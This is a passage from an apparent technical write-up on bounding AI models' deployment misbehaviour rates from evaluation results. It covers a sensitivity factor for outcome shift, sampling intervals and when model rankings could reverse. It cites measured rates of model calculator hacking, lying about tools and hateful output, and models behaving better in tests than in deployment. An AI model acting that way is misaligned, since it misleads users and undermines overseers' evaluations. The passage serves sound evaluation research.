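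The bound assumes exact weights and results, so a report should also show sampling error. Suppose set 2 from the earlier example gives a weighted rate of 64 per 100,000 with a standard error of 19. The 95% interval runs from about 27 to 101. Dividing its lower end by $G$ and multiplying its upper end by $G$ gives the last column below.

| $G$ | Range from outcome shift alone | Range including sampling error |
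|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 27 to 101 |
| 1.5 | 43 to 96 | 18 to 152 |
| 2 | 32 to 128 | 14 to 202 |
| 3 | 21 to 192 | 9 to 303 |

It also helps to report the value of $G$ at which the decision would change. If the developer's limit is 150 per 100,000, the upper end of the range in the last column exceeds it when $G$ reaches about 1.5. A reader who considers a twofold difference plausible will then know that the forecast doesn't establish whether the rate is within the limit.

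Separate limits for different categories can narrow the range. In the two-world example, a single limit of $G=10$ gives a range of 3 to 295 per 100,000. If the evaluator is confident that only sensitive requests could be affected, the range is 11.5 to 209.5, which just includes world B.

No finite $G$ covers inputs that the test lacks. If such inputs make up 5% of deployment and their misbehaviour rate could be as high as 1,000 per 100,000, the evaluator has to add 50 per 100,000 to the upper end. If the test finds no misbehaviour in a category, multiplying the observed rate by $G$ still gives zero, so the calculation should start from the highest rate that the results allow.

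Past back-tests can suggest a minimum for $G$, preferably a separate one for each kind of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, the simulated environment alone caused an error of at least a factor of 8 in the rate of calculator hacking, so $G=2$ would have been far too low. Choosing $G$ for a new model is still a judgement, and the evaluator should make it before seeing any deployment results.

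The same reasoning shows how much outcome shift could reverse a ranking. Suppose two models have weighted rates $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the lower. If each rate may be wrong by a factor of up to $G$ in either direction, the order can reverse once

$$G > \sqrt{b/a}.$$

For hateful content, OpenAI's simulated rates rose from 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The forecast direction proved correct, but a $G$ of just over 1.3 would have been enough to reverse it. If one of the rates is already known, only the other can be wrong, so $G$ has to exceed $b/a$ to reverse the order. GPT-5.2's known rate of lying about tools was 65 per 100,000 and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198, so reversing that forecast's direction would have taken a $G$ of more than 3. If outcome shift multiplied both models' rates by the same factor, the order would not change.

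Outcome shift can also change which evaluation set is best. In the three-set example, set 2 had a typical weighted error of 19 per 100,000, compared with 29 for set 3. If the model behaved better on set 2 than in deployment, while set 3 remained accurate, set 2 would have the larger error once it understated every rate by a factor of about 1.7.
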